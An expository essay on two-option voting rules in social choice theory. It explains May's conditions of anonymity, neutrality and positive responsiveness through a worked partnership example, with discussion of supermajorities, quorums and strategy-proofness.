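# Neutrality, Positive Responsiveness and Voting Rules That Let a Coalition Override the Majority

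## Choosing between two options: the setting

Social choice theory is the study of how a group turns its members' votes or preferences into one decision. The simplest case is a choice between two options, x and y. For example, suppose a firm has five partners, two of whom founded it. Under the partnership agreement, an option wins if both founders vote for it; otherwise the option with more votes wins. If the founders vote for x and the other three partners vote for y, x wins with two votes against three.

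That looks unfair, and perhaps it is, but the agreement satisfies two conditions that social choice theorists commonly impose on voting rules. Neutrality requires a rule to treat the two options alike. If the founders had wanted y and the other three x, y would have won. Positive responsiveness requires that an option which wins or ties should win outright once any ballot moves towards it. Any unfairness lies in how the agreement treats the partners, not in how it treats x and y. We need a few definitions to describe that unfairness and to ask whether a rule like this could ever treat voters as equals.

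### Ballots, profiles and rules

Each voter casts a ballot of +1 for x, −1 for y, or 0 for indifference or abstention. Adding up the ballots shows which option leads, and changing every sign turns each vote for one option into a vote for the other. A profile lists every voter's ballot in a fixed order. With the founders as voters 1 and 2, the partners' vote is the profile (+1, +1, −1, −1, −1). Five voters with three possible ballots each can produce 3⁵ = 243 profiles.

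A voting rule is a function that assigns an outcome to every profile: +1 if x wins, −1 if y wins, and 0 for a tie. It must give exactly one outcome for every combination of ballots, including the one where all five partners abstain. The rule does not cover what the group does after a tie, such as tossing a coin, voting again or leaving things as they are. Adding such a step would make it a different rule.

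A rule is the complete table of profiles and outcomes, whatever instructions are used to fill it in. Christian List, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, draws two consequences from this. First, different instructions can define the same rule. "Count the votes on each side and compare" and "add up the ballots and look at the sign" agree on every profile, so they define one rule. Second, a rule belongs to a fixed set of voters, so majority voting among three people and majority voting among five are, strictly, two different functions, even though they use the same instructions.

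Under simple majority rule, the option with more votes wins, and equal numbers of votes give a tie. Below are the rule's results for a few of the 243 profiles for five voters.

| Profile | Votes for x | Votes for y | Outcome under simple majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1, −1, −1, −1) | 2 | 3 | −1 (y wins) |
| (−1, −1, +1, +1, +1) | 3 | 2 | +1 (x wins) |
| (+1, +1, −1, −1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 (tie) |
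| (+1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | +1 (x wins) |
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 (tie) |

The top row shows the partners' vote, which y wins under this rule. In the fourth row, a single vote is enough to win because everyone else abstains. Simple majority rule compares the votes cast for each side, so an option can win without the support of half the electorate.

The table for five voters has 243 rows, and a voting rule may put any of three outcomes in each row, so there are 3²⁴³ possible rules, a number with 116 digits. They include simple majority rule, the partnership agreement and dictatorships, which copy the ballot of one fixed voter. They also include the inverse majority rule, which List mentions as a far-fetched case, where the option that the majority rejects wins. There are too many rules to compare one by one, so the practical way to choose is to set conditions and see which rules meet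 them.

### Anonymity

The condition that the partnership agreement fails is anonymity: exchanging ballots between voters never changes the outcome, so only the numbers count.

The failure appears when voter 2, a founder, and voter 3, a non-founder, exchange ballots. The profile (+1, +1, −1, −1, −1) becomes (+1, −1, +1, −1, −1). There are still two votes for x and three for y, but the founders now disagree, so the option with more votes wins and the result changes from x to y. Under simple majority rule, such an exchange cannot change the result because it leaves both totals the same.

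A single exchange that changes the outcome shows that a rule is not anonymous, whereas proving that a rule is anonymous requires showing that no exchange in any profile changes the outcome. Repeated exchanges can put a set of ballots in any order, so an anonymous rule can depend only on how many ballots are +1, how many are −1 and how many are 0. It can therefore be applied to unsigned ballots, but the partnership agreement cannot, because it depends on which ballots came from the founders.

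Anonymity greatly reduces the number of possible rules. With five voters, there are only 21 ways to divide the ballots among the three kinds, so an anonymous rule has to specify 21 outcomes instead of 243, and there are 3²¹ such rules, a little over ten billion. Many of these are still bad. The inverse majority rule is anonymous, and so is a rule that declares a tie unless all five voters agree. A rule that always declares x the winner is also anonymous, since it treats voters alike by ignoring all of them.

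The mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, wrote that the condition could be called anonymity but that "a more usual label is equality". Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2021) quote this remark in *Equitable Voting Rules* in order to question it. Anonymity rules out privileged voters, but they doubt that it is the only condition that does.

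### Winning coalitions

A set of voters is a winning coalition if, whenever they all vote for the same option, that option wins however the others vote. Under the partnership agreement, the founders, voters 1 and 2, form a winning coalition. Under simple majority rule with five voters, any three voters do, because the other two can't outvote them. Under a dictatorship, the dictator alone is a winning coalition. If the outcome is a tie unless all five voters agree, the only winning coalition is the whole electorate.

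A coalition is winning only if it gets its choice whatever the others do, so being on the side that won a particular vote is not enough. In the fourth row of the table, voter 1 votes for x, the others abstain, and x wins. Voter 1 alone is not a winning coalition, because y would have won if two others had voted for it.

A winning coalition must be able to secure either option. Suppose that x needs four votes out of five and y wins otherwise, as when a club requires a large majority to change its statutes. Any two voters can then secure y by voting for it, because x can get at most three votes. But they cannot secure x, so they do not count as a winning coalition.

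The definition implies that any two winning coalitions share at least one voter. Suppose two winning coalitions had no member in common. Then every member of the first could vote for x while every member of the second voted for y. The outcome of that profile would be +1 because the first coalition is winning, and −1 because the second is. This is impossible, because a voting rule gives each profile only one outcome.

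A shared member prevents the contradiction, because that person has one ballot and cannot vote for x with one coalition and for y with the other. Under simple majority rule with five voters, any two coalitions of three must share a member, since two separate coalitions would need six people. Under the partnership agreement, the two founders are a winning coalition, so the other three partners, who share no member with them, are not, although they outnumber the founders. The three win by voting together unless both founders vote against them.

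The argument does not apply to the club's rule because the proof needs coalitions that can impose either option. Under the club's rule, voters 1 and 2 can impose y, and so can voters 3 and 4. These pairs have no voter in common, but they cannot conflict because neither can impose x.

### Decisive chance

Winning coalitions describe which groups can force an outcome. A single voter seldom can, but their ballot may still sometimes settle the result. The usual measure of how often this happens is what this report calls the voter's decisive chance, the probability that their ballot settles the outcome when each of the others votes for x or y by a fair coin flip. Specialists call it the Banzhaf index, after John Banzhaf, though Lionel Penrose arrived at the same idea earlier, in 1946.

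With three voters and simple majority rule, voters 2 and 3 can vote in four equally likely ways: both for x, both for y, or one for each, which can happen in two ways. Voter 1's ballot decides the outcome only if they split, because otherwise they already form a majority. They split in two of the four cases, so voter 1 is decisive with probability 1/2.

With five voters, the four other than voter 1 can vote in 2⁴ = 16 equally likely ways. Voter 1 decides the outcome only when those four split two against two. There are six ways to choose which two vote for x, so the chance that voter 1 is decisive is 6/16, or 3/8.

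The general pattern for an odd number n of voters is the number of ways to split the n − 1 others into equal halves, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. For seven voters that gives 20/64, or 5/16. For 101 it gives about 0.08. The chance falls more slowly than one might guess, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of n, so that an electorate four times as large halves it and does not quarter it. (Odd numbers keep the calculation clean. If nobody abstains, an odd electorate cannot tie under simple majority rule, so a decisive ballot always decides between x and y and never between a win and a tie.)

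The three voters' chances of being decisive, 1/2 each, add up to more than one because two voters can be decisive in the same vote. When two voters choose x and the third chooses y, both voters on the winning side are decisive, because either could have reversed the result by switching. When all three agree, nobody is decisive. Six of the eight possible profiles are split two to one and so have two decisive voters each, which gives an average of one and a half decisive voters per vote.

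The coin flips keep voters' opinions out of the calculation, so that the result depends only on the voting rule. A dictator's chance of being decisive is 1 and everyone else's is 0, whether or not the others like the dictator's choices. The coin flips aren't meant to describe how people vote. Real voters' opinions are correlated, and a voter in a body that always divides four to one along the same lines will never be decisive, whatever the formula gives.

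### Where the question came from

In eighteenth-century France, the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda each examined how particular voting procedures behaved. The modern study of voting methods dates from the economist Kenneth Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). According to Michael Morreau's *Arrow's Theorem* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014), Arrow's approach was new because he began with the properties one might want a procedure to have and then asked which procedures have them. He found that, for three or more options, no procedure has all of a short list of reasonable-looking properties.

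Condorcet had already found the source of the problem. Suppose three people rank three options, the first in the order a, b, c, the second b, c, a and the third c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so majority voting on pairs produces a cycle. With only two options, no such cycle can arise, and a question like Arrow's can have a positive answer.

In *Econometrica*, May asked which conditions single out simple majority rule when a group chooses between two options. He thought the answer would go a long way, because a group's choices among many options could be built up from its choices between pairs. Arrow disagreed. Hansen (2009), in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, slides named after May's paper, quotes Arrow's reply that pairwise choices determine the rest only if the group's preferences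 never form a cycle, and that with more than two options many methods, including plurality voting, meet May's conditions. Arrow seems to be right, but May's proof still holds that, for two options, simple majority rule is the only voting rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness together. For five voters, about ten billion rules are anonymous, and only one of them also meets the other two conditions.

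## Neutrality: treating the two options alike

Neutrality excludes any rule that favours one option somewhere in its table, as nearly all of the ten billion anonymous rules for five voters do. Such a rule may require more votes for x to win than for y, or make x the winner of every tie.

Let f be a voting rule, φ a profile and f(φ) the outcome. Write −φ for the profile with the sign of every ballot changed. The rule is neutral if

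f(−φ) = −f(φ) for every profile φ.

So if x wins under φ, y must win under −φ, and if φ gives a tie, so does −φ. Peter Fishburn calls this condition duality in *The Theory of Social Choice* (1973). Robert Goodin and Christian List use the same formula in *Special Majorities Rationalized* (2003) but call it symmetry.

A neutral rule gives a tie when everyone abstains. Every vote in the profile φ is then 0, so φ = −φ. Neutrality requires f(φ) = −f(φ), which holds only if f(φ) = 0.

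The other 242 profiles for five voters form 121 pairs, and a neutral rule's outcome for one profile in a pair determines its outcome for the other, so there are 3¹²¹ neutral rules. Some of them are very odd. Dictatorships are neutral, and so are the inverse majority rule and the rule that always declares a tie.

### Four rules that fail

A single profile is enough to show that a rule is not neutral. In the table, x stands for a change or a conviction, and y stands for the status quo or an acquittal.

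| Rule | Votes (x–y) | Winner | Votes after reversal (x–y) | Winner | Winner under neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change needs two thirds of nine voters | 5–4 | y | 4–5 | y | x |
| Twelve jurors convict only if unanimous, and otherwise acquit | 11–1 | y | 1–11 | y | x |
| Four members vote, and the chair must break ties for the status quo | 2–2 | y | 2–2 | y | x |
| Four members vote, and x wins every tie | 2–2 | x | 2–2 | x | y |

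The two-thirds rule keeps the status quo, y, when five of the nine voters want x and also when four do. When x wins six votes to three, reversing every vote makes y win, as neutrality requires. The rule fails this requirement only when x has four or five votes, which happens in 252 of the 512 ways nine people can vote without abstaining.

Groups also differ over what they take two thirds of. Fishburn separates rules that count all voters, where an abstention works like a vote for the status quo, from rules that count only the votes cast. If x needs more than two thirds of the votes cast, six to three is not enough, but five to two is, so x wins if one voter on each side abstains. Under either version the status quo wins when everyone abstains, which breaks neutrality. Hansen's slides on May contain a variant without that defect, in which x wins with more than twice as many votes as y, ties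 with exactly twice as many and otherwise loses. If nobody votes, the result is a tie, because 0 is twice 0. But the rule still isn't neutral, because y wins a five-to-four vote whichever option has the five votes. A group could restore neutrality by declaring a tie whenever neither option has more than twice as many votes as the other, but the rule would then violate positive responsiveness.

The jury rule violates neutrality in every profile except the two unanimous ones. If a court instead requires unanimity for either verdict and otherwise declares a hung jury, the rule is neutral, and eleven to one and one to eleven both give a tie. But if the court releases the defendant for good after a hung jury, the hung jury has the same effect as an acquittal, and the procedure as a whole is the biased one in the table.

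A casting vote need not violate neutrality. Fishburn represents a chair who breaks ties freely by giving the chair's ballot a weight of 3 and everyone else's a weight of 2, so the extra weight matters only when the votes are otherwise equal. If the chair and one other member vote for x, two vote for y and one abstains, x wins by five to four, and reversing the ballots makes y win by five to four. The chair in the table must instead protect the status quo, and this instruction works like an extra ballot for y that doesn't reverse with the others.

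The rule that gives ties to x departs least from simple majority rule. With five voters, it differs only in the 51 profiles where the two options get equal votes, and it violates neutrality in all of them. Fishburn defines a weaker condition, weak duality, which exempts exactly those profiles.

### Voters, options and ties

Anonymity is about swapping ballots between voters, while neutrality is about swapping the two options. All four rules in the table are anonymous, since only the vote counts matter, but none is neutral. The partnership agreement is neutral but not anonymous.

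The political philosopher Thomas Christiano says that a procedure favours an option if that option needs fewer votes to pass. This works well for anonymous rules, but under the partnership agreement x can win or lose with two votes depending on who cast them, so there is no single number to compare. The formula covers both anonymous rules and rules like this one.

A two-thirds rule gives extra weight to whoever votes for the status quo, so four supporters of the status quo can defeat five opponents. Goodin and List cite Reimer's 1951 complaint that such rules give the minority's views more weight than the majority's. The complaint is partly right, but any of the five could gain the extra weight by changing sides, whereas a founder in the partnership has it whichever way they vote.

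Neutrality is also different from never having ties. The rule that always declares a tie is neutral, and the rule that always picks x never ties but is not neutral. Fishburn gives an example of a rule that nearly has both properties. Three voters have weights 4, 3 and 2. Any two of them outvote the third, and if one abstains, the heavier of the other two prevails, so the only tie comes when all three abstain. If the group declares x the winner in that case, the rule has no ties and violates neutrality in only one of the 27 profiles. Fishburn remarks that this would not matter to voters who are really indifferent. That seems right, though it would matter to voters who abstained for some other reason.

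### Power in both directions

Neutrality doesn't limit how much power a group of voters has, but it requires the group to have the same power over both options. Suppose a neutral rule lets a coalition secure x by voting for it together, however the others vote. Take any profile φ in which the whole coalition votes for y. In −φ they all vote for x, so x wins, and by neutrality y wins in φ. The coalition can therefore secure y too, which makes it a winning coalition. The two founders have this kind of power. The club's rule is not neutral, because it lets two members secure y but not x.

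A one-way veto also violates neutrality. Suppose five people choose between a proposal x and an alternative y by simple majority, but voter 1 can block x. If voter 1 opposes x and the other four support it, y wins. If all five reverse their votes, voter 1 alone supports x and y wins again, although neutrality now requires x to win. An executive who can stop a bill but not enact one has a one-way veto. A two-way veto, which lets voter 1 block either option and produces a tie when used, is neutral.

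Goodin and List prove a general version for groups of a given size: under a neutral rule, if any k voters can block x, any k voters can block y. Suppose nine people all vote and any four can block x. By neutrality, any four can also block y. If five vote for x and four for y, each side has enough voters to block the other's option, so the rule has to declare a tie even though x has more votes. A group that wants to give every minority of four a veto must accept such ties or give up neutrality. The result does not apply to the partnership agreement, which gives power to one particular pair.

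### Several questions at once

When a group decides several questions, "neutral" can also mean that the rule treats the questions alike. *Liquid Democracy* (2016), a paper on voting over sets of yes-or-no issues, uses the word this way and calls a rule unbiased if it treats yes and no alike on each issue. May's neutrality condition corresponds to unbiasedness. A rule that requires two thirds for a yes on every issue is neutral in the paper's sense but biased toward no.

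Morreau, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a condition called Strong Neutrality, which requires a rule to treat any two pairs of options the same way whenever the pattern of preferences over them is the same. May's condition is the special case in which the second pair is the first in reverse order.

Strong Neutrality has a serious drawback: it forbids giving different people power over different questions. Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, begins with the objection that majority decision is illiberal. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would like your walls white. Suppose Ann decides the colour of her walls and Bob the colour of his. Each can choose either colour, so the rule for each question satisfies f(−φ) = −f(φ). If Ann votes for pink and Bob for white on both questions, Ann's walls become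 pink and Bob's white. The same ballots give different results, which Strong Neutrality forbids. Salles and Zhang, in *Rights Revisited, and Limited*, note that one can read Sen's condition as a violation of neutrality, as an unequal distribution of power, or as both.

Once there are three options, personal spheres can make the group's preferences form a cycle like Condorcet's. In Sen's example, a prude would most like nobody to read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, would next choose to read it himself, and would least like a lewd neighbour to read it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, then to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. If each decides about his own reading, the group prefers nobody reading it to the prude reading it, and the neighbour reading it to nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the neighbour reading it, which completes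 the cycle.

### Should a rule be neutral?

The argument for neutrality is that no option deserves a head start without a reason. Goodin and List quote the political theorist Brian Barry's complaint that, under a special-majority rule, the status quo could not get the required majority either. In the nine-voter example, change needs six votes, so four votes are enough to keep the status quo.

The choice of default can also be arbitrary. Suppose five of nine legislators support a law, and overriding the default takes a two-thirds majority. If the law stays in force until repealed, the four opponents can't remove it, but if it lapses unless renewed, the five supporters can't keep it. An expiry clause therefore reverses the result even though the legislators' opinions about the two options are the same. Goodin and List add that a federation such as the European Union may have no single status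 quo, since each member state starts with its own law.

Still, there may be good reasons to give one option a head start. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* argues that a breach of neutrality shows only that the privilege needs a justification, and offers three. Special interests push for spending, so a three-fifths requirement to approve it offsets their influence. Constitutional provisions last a long time and are hard to repeal, so they should have to meet a higher standard. And a group that tends to overspend can sensibly make spending harder to approve, just as people who tend to overeat can make it harder for themselves to decide to eat. The comparison with overeating seems weak, because an overeater accepts the restriction voluntarily, while a three-fifths rule also binds members who deny that the group spends too much, and that may be the question they are voting on.

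A better reason for favouring one option is that some changes are irreversible. If a council votes five to four to demolish a hall, a member who regrets it a month later cannot undo the demolition, whereas the council can reconsider a decision to keep the hall. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) defends supermajorities partly as protection against such accidental majorities. This argument justifies a head start for whichever option leaves the other open, which is not always the status quo. If the hall will collapse without repairs, doing nothing is the irreversible choice, and the repairs should get the head start.

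People also rely on existing law when they sign contracts and buy houses, so a law that changes with every five-to-four vote harms them even if each version is reasonable. Amending the United States Constitution requires the approval of 38 of the 50 states, which makes such reversals rare. But rules that protect reliance preserve bad laws as well as good ones. Legislators can also reduce the harm with notice periods and transitional arrangements, which leave the voting rule neutral.

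Another defence of supermajority rules is that they protect minorities, but they protect only minorities that prefer the status quo. As List points out, if a decision needs a share q of the votes, any minority larger than 1 − q can veto it. With a two-thirds rule and nine voters, four people can block a change. But four people who suffer under the status quo need two allies to change it, instead of the one they would need under majority rule.

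The strongest reason to depart from neutrality comes from criminal trials, where convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Goodin and List analyse this with Condorcet's jury model, in which jurors judge independently and each is right with the same probability. Suppose that probability is 0.7 and that guilt and innocence are equally likely before the vote. The odds of guilt are then (0.7/0.3)ᵐ to 1, where m is the number of votes to convict minus the number to acquit. A vote of seven to five for conviction makes guilt about 84 per cent likely, and eight to four makes it about 97 per cent likely. If "beyond reasonable doubt" means at least 95 per cent likely, the jury should convict at eight to four but acquit at seven to five, even though a defendant acquitted by that vote is probably guilty.

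This justifies a bias, but its size needs a justification too. In the model, unanimity goes far beyond a 95 per cent standard. Real jurors, however, deliberate together and may share the same mistakes, so a large margin is weaker evidence than the formula suggests. A defender of neutrality can accept all of this, because jurors are judging a question of fact, not pressing their own interests, and making "guilty" harder to reach than "not guilty" does not wrong them. In civil trials, where neither side has such a claim to protection, courts decide on the balance of probabilities.

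## Positive responsiveness: one changed ballot breaks a tie

Neutrality does not require the outcome to follow the votes, so it admits the inverse majority rule and the rule that always declares a tie. Positive responsiveness, the last of May's conditions, excludes both. Hansen's slides give it in May's form. Take a profile φ in which x wins or ties, and let one voter's ballot rise, from −1 to 0, from 0 to +1 or from −1 to +1, while all the others stay the same. Call the new profile φ′. The rule is positively responsive if, for every such pair of profiles,

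f(φ) = 0 or f(φ) = +1 implies f(φ′) = +1.

The formula is written for x, but it implies the same property for y. Suppose y wins or ties, and one ballot then moves towards y. If x won or tied after the move, moving the ballot back would restore the original profile and make x the outright winner, which contradicts the assumption. So y wins after the move.

Positive responsiveness has two parts. The first, monotonicity, is that a change of ballots towards an option never makes its outcome worse. The second, which we can call the tie clause, is that any single change towards an option breaks a tie in its favour. Fishburn illustrates monotonicity with a fire that destroys the ballot box before the count, so that everyone has to vote again. Those who voted for x do so again, and those who abstained either abstain again or vote for x. Whatever the others do, x must do at least as well as it would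 have the first time.

Neither condition implies the other. The rule that declares a tie unless all five voters agree is monotone, but it violates the tie clause, because x still ties when its votes rise from three to four. Another rule makes x win if an odd number of people vote for it and y win otherwise. It never produces a tie, so it can't violate the tie clause, but it isn't monotone, because a second vote for x makes x lose.

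Together the two demands leave little room for ties. Moving five ballots from y to x one step at a time takes ten steps, two per ballot. Under a positively responsive rule, at most one profile along the way can be a tie, because the step after a tie makes x win and monotonicity keeps x winning. Under the unanimity rule, all nine profiles between the two ends are ties.

### Voting alone

Under a neutral rule, there is a tie when everyone abstains. If one person then votes for x, the tie clause makes x the winner, and by monotonicity x still wins if more people vote for it. So under a neutral and positively responsive rule, an option wins whenever somebody votes for it and nobody votes against it.

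Anyone who votes alone therefore decides the result, so no voter is powerless in every profile. Under the partnership agreement, for example, the most junior partner decides if the other four abstain.

Fishburn mentions an argument against the tie clause: a group may want only certain members to be able to break a tie, or may consider someone ineligible to influence a decision. The second case seems easy to handle, because a voting rule is defined for a fixed set of voters and the group can leave the ineligible person out. But a group that lets junior members vote and reserves tie-breaking for senior ones must reject the condition.

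### Rules that pass and rules that fail

The table applies the conditions to eight rules for five voters. The last column shows how many of the 243 profiles end in a tie.

| Rule | Neutral | Monotone | Any change breaks a tie | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority rule | yes | yes | yes | 51 |
| Partnership agreement | yes | yes | yes | 45 |
| Ranked list of dictators | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
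| x needs four votes, otherwise y wins | no | yes | yes (there are none) | 0 |
| One dictator | yes | yes | no | 81 |
| The winner needs a lead of two votes | yes | yes | no | 141 |
| The winner needs three votes | yes | yes | no | 141 |
| Simple majority, but void unless three people vote | yes | no | no | 81 |

The partnership agreement produces a tie only when the votes are equal and the founders have not both voted for the same option. Changing one ballot towards x then puts x ahead and cannot unite the founders behind y, so x wins. If x has already won, changing another ballot towards it cannot remove its lead in votes or the founders' joint support, whichever gave it the win.

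A plain dictatorship fails positive responsiveness because when the dictator abstains, the result is a tie that nobody else can break. A ranked list of dictators passes. The outcome is the ballot of the first person on the list who doesn't abstain, so a tie occurs only when all five abstain, and any ballot breaks it. Bartholdi and colleagues describe a milder version that also passes, in which the chair of a hiring committee decides alone unless indifferent, in which case the committee decides by majority.

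When nobody abstains, the ranked list gives the same results as the plain dictatorship. The fifth person on the list matters only if the other four abstain, which is one of the 81 ways those four can vote. That person's decisive chance is zero because it is calculated assuming that everyone votes. Positive responsiveness guarantees each voter some influence in at least one profile, but possibly no more than that.

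*The forgotten decision rules* (Llamazares 2005) studies vote-lead rules, under which an option wins if it leads by more than a fixed number k of votes, and otherwise the result is a tie. Setting k = 0 gives simple majority rule, and setting k to one less than the number of voters gives unanimity. All these rules are anonymous, neutral and monotone, but only k = 0 satisfies the tie clause. With k = 1, as in the table, the result is still a tie after a voter turns 1–1 into 2–1.

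The club's rule, under which x needs four votes out of five, makes the opposite trade. It gives up neutrality and satisfies positive responsiveness, because it never ties and more votes for x can't make x lose. Hermida-Rivera (2025), in *A Note on Qualified Majority Voting Rules*, shows exactly how much neutrality such a rule keeps. For a quota q of more than half the voters, the rules under which one option needs q votes and otherwise loses are the only no-tie rules that are anonymous, monotone and "q-neutral", meaning that reversing all the ballots changes the winner exactly when some option has at least q votes. In the club, a reversal changes the winner of a four-to-one vote but not of a three-to-two vote. (Hermida-Rivera calls the monotonicity condition "responsiveness", so the word alone doesn't show whether an author includes the tie clause.)

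### Quorums

A turnout quorum fails the more basic demand, monotonicity. Suppose nine people may vote and the result is void unless at least five do. Three vote for x, two vote for y, and x wins. If one of y's voters stays home instead, x leads three to one, but only four people have voted and the result is void. One ballot has moved towards x, from −1 to 0, but x has gone from winning to a tie.

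The same thing can happen to a supporter. Pauly (2013), in *Characterizing referenda with quorums via strategy-proofness*, considers five voters and a quorum of three. Two vote for y, two abstain, and the fifth prefers x. If the fifth voter votes for x, turnout reaches three and y wins by two to one. If the fifth voter stays home, the result is void. Specialists call this the no-show paradox.

Many countries use such quorums. According to Pauly, referendums in Italy, Poland and Portugal are valid only if turnout reaches 50 per cent, and local ones in Rotterdam only if it reaches 30 per cent. Usually the status quo stands if too few people vote, which gives its supporters a reason to stay at home. In the Dutch local referendums, the city council votes on the matter instead, so a void result is not a win for either side.

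Pauly recommends replacing turnout quorums with a quorum on the winning side's votes. Denmark and some German states have a version of this rule, where change needs both a majority and a minimum number of votes in favour. A vote against change then never helps to validate the result, and such rules are monotone. The symmetric version, where either option needs the minimum, still violates the tie clause. If the winner needs three votes, a voter who turns 1–0 into 2–0 leaves the result a tie.

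Pauly proves that these symmetric rules are the only ones that meet the following conditions. They must be anonymous and neutral, and an option that everyone votes for must win. Anyone who prefers a win for their side to a void result, and a void result to a defeat, must have a ballot that is best for them whatever the others do. And if a vote is void although one side leads, it must stay void when some voters drop out. Vote-lead rules fail this condition. With k = 1, a 3–2 vote for x is void, but x wins if the two voters against it drop out.

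Pauly also cites a statistical comparison of European countries by Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, who found that turnout quorums reduce turnout and that quorums on votes in favour do not. However, Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko (2023), in *Approval vs. Participation Quorums*, model voters for whom voting has a cost. For quorums of equal strictness, of either kind, they find at most two types of stable, non-trivial equilibrium, and in one of them supporters of the status quo deliberately abstain. Monotonicity ensures that a vote never harms the side it supports, but people may still abstain if they decide that voting isn't worth the cost.

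### Truthful voting

When everyone votes for x or y and the rule never ties, positive responsiveness reduces to monotonicity because its tie clause never applies. Monotonicity is then equivalent to strategy-proofness, meaning that no voter can ever gain by casting a false ballot.

Under a monotone rule, a voter who prefers x can't turn a loss for x into a win by voting for y instead. If a rule is not monotone, there is a profile in which x wins but would lose if one person switched their vote from y to x. If that person prefers x, they do better by voting for y.

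With abstentions and ties, the equivalence still holds for the voters in Pauly's theorem, who rank a tie between victory and defeat. It fails for voters with other priorities. For example, someone who prefers x but cares most about a valid result may vote for y when y leads and is one vote short of its quorum. For voters who rank a tie in the middle, monotonicity means that an honest ballot never hurts them, and the tie clause adds that it always helps them when the result would be a tie without it.

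A voting rule can give voters unequal power and still give them no reason to misreport their preferences. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou (2024), in *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice*, build on Hervé Moulin's theorem describing all neutral, strategy-proof rules when everyone must choose an option. They show that any such rule can be carried out by consulting groups of voters in sequence. If the members of the first group agree, their choice is final. If not, the question goes to the next group, and so on down to a single person. In their example, seven professors choose between two job candidates. The two full professors vote first, then the two associate professors, then two of the three assistant professors, and then the remaining assistant professor.

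The partnership agreement has the same form when everyone votes. If the two founders agree, their choice wins. If they disagree, their votes cancel out and the other three partners decide by majority. This amounts to asking partners 3 and 4, and then partner 5 if those two disagree. No partner can gain by voting against the option they prefer, although the two founders can defeat the other three partners.

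### One vote among millions

Critics of positive responsiveness mostly object to its tie clause, not to monotonicity. Krukowski (2023), in *Majority rule as a unique voting method in elections with multiple candidates*, quotes Campbell and Kelly (2000), who wrote that "it is not at all clear why" positive responsiveness should be imposed. Krukowski also calls the axiom stringent, but his formula for it covers only options that have already won, not ties. The unanimity rule satisfies that formula, so he must find the tie clause too strong, which he states only in his verbal explanation.

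The usual objection is that a single vote should not carry so much weight in a large electorate. Llamazares illustrates this with 101 voters. Under simple majority rule, x wins by one vote to none even if the other hundred people abstain. If x wins by 51 to 50, a single voter who changes sides makes y the winner.

Requiring the votes of more than half of all voters addresses the worry about low support, since one vote is no longer enough to win, but not the worry about narrow margins. With 101 voters, one person who changes sides can still reverse a vote of 51 to 50. The rule also lets x win with 51 votes to 50 but not with 50 to none, which Llamazares calls paradoxical. A vote-lead rule, which requires a lead of more than k votes, addresses both worries. With k = 25, an option needs at least 26 votes if nobody opposes it and 27 if one person does, and at least 26 people must change sides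 to turn a win for x into a win for y.

That makes the result more stable, but one ballot can still decide it. Llamazares proves that this is true of every rule that doesn't ignore the votes altogether. If x doesn't win in one profile but wins in another, and the ballots of the first are changed into those of the second one voter at a time, some single change must make x the winner. With k = 25, this happens between 25–0 and 26–0. Under the vote-lead rule, one ballot can turn a win into a tie but not into a loss, and whether that helps depends on what the group does after a tie. If the status quo stands, the 26th vote for change is as decisive as the first vote is under simple majority rule.

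Under any sensible rule one vote sometimes decides the outcome, so the complaint that one vote shouldn't matter so much is a weak objection to the tie clause. A stronger objection is that a lead of one vote out of millions is too little evidence of what the group wants, and that declaring a tie would be more honest.

### Substitutes

Several authors have characterised simple majority rule without the tie clause. Llamazares gives two ways of doing so.

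Another way to characterise simple majority rule uses cancellation, which means that if two people vote for opposite options, the outcome stays the same when both abstain instead. Under this condition, a 3–2 vote has the same result as a 2–1 vote, which has the same result as a 1–0 vote. If an unopposed option always wins, the option with more votes must win all three. Cancellation, neutrality and the victory of unopposed options therefore characterise simple majority rule. Here we assume that an unopposed option wins, whereas earlier we proved it from positive responsiveness and neutrality. If we instead assume only that an option wins when everyone votes for it, and add anonymity and monotonicity, cancellation leads to the whole family of vote-lead rules.

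Cancellation makes voters nearly equal, even though it looks like a condition only on ballots. When the founders vote for x and the other three partners for y, x wins. If one founder and one of the others abstain instead, y wins by two votes to one. The agreement therefore violates cancellation, which assumes that any two opposite votes have the same weight. Anyone asking whether voters can be equal in some way other than anonymity can't start from this axiom.

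Llamazares takes the other route, decisiveness, and shows that simple majority rule is the most decisive of all anonymous, neutral and monotone rules, meaning that whenever any of them picks a winner, simple majority rule picks the same one. Suppose such a rule made x win with two votes against three. By neutrality, y would win if x had three votes and y had two. But anonymity means only the numbers count, so one voter's change from y to x leads from the first result to the second, and by monotonicity x should still win, which is a contradiction. If the votes are equal, anonymity and neutrality force a tie. So an option can win only when it has more votes, and then simple majority rule picks it too.

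This keeps monotonicity and replaces the tie clause with a preference for fewer ties, which seems to be most of what people want from the clause. It also requires anonymity. Simple majority has 51 ties, the partnership agreement has 45, and the ranked list of dictators has one, so a group that cared only about having as few ties as possible would choose the ranked list.

In 2003 Gerhard Woeginger proposed reducibility to subsocieties as a substitute for positive responsiveness. Each voter is left out in turn, and the results among the remaining voters are treated as ballots. Applying the rule to these ballots must give the same outcome as the original vote. Under majority rule, if x leads by 3–2, leaving out one of its supporters gives a tie, and leaving out one of its opponents gives x a 3–1 win. That makes three ties and two wins for x, so x wins again. The condition rules out the rule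 under which an option wins only if nobody opposes it. If two people vote for x and one for y, that rule gives a tie, but the three smaller votes give two ties and one win for x, and applying the rule to those results makes x the winner.

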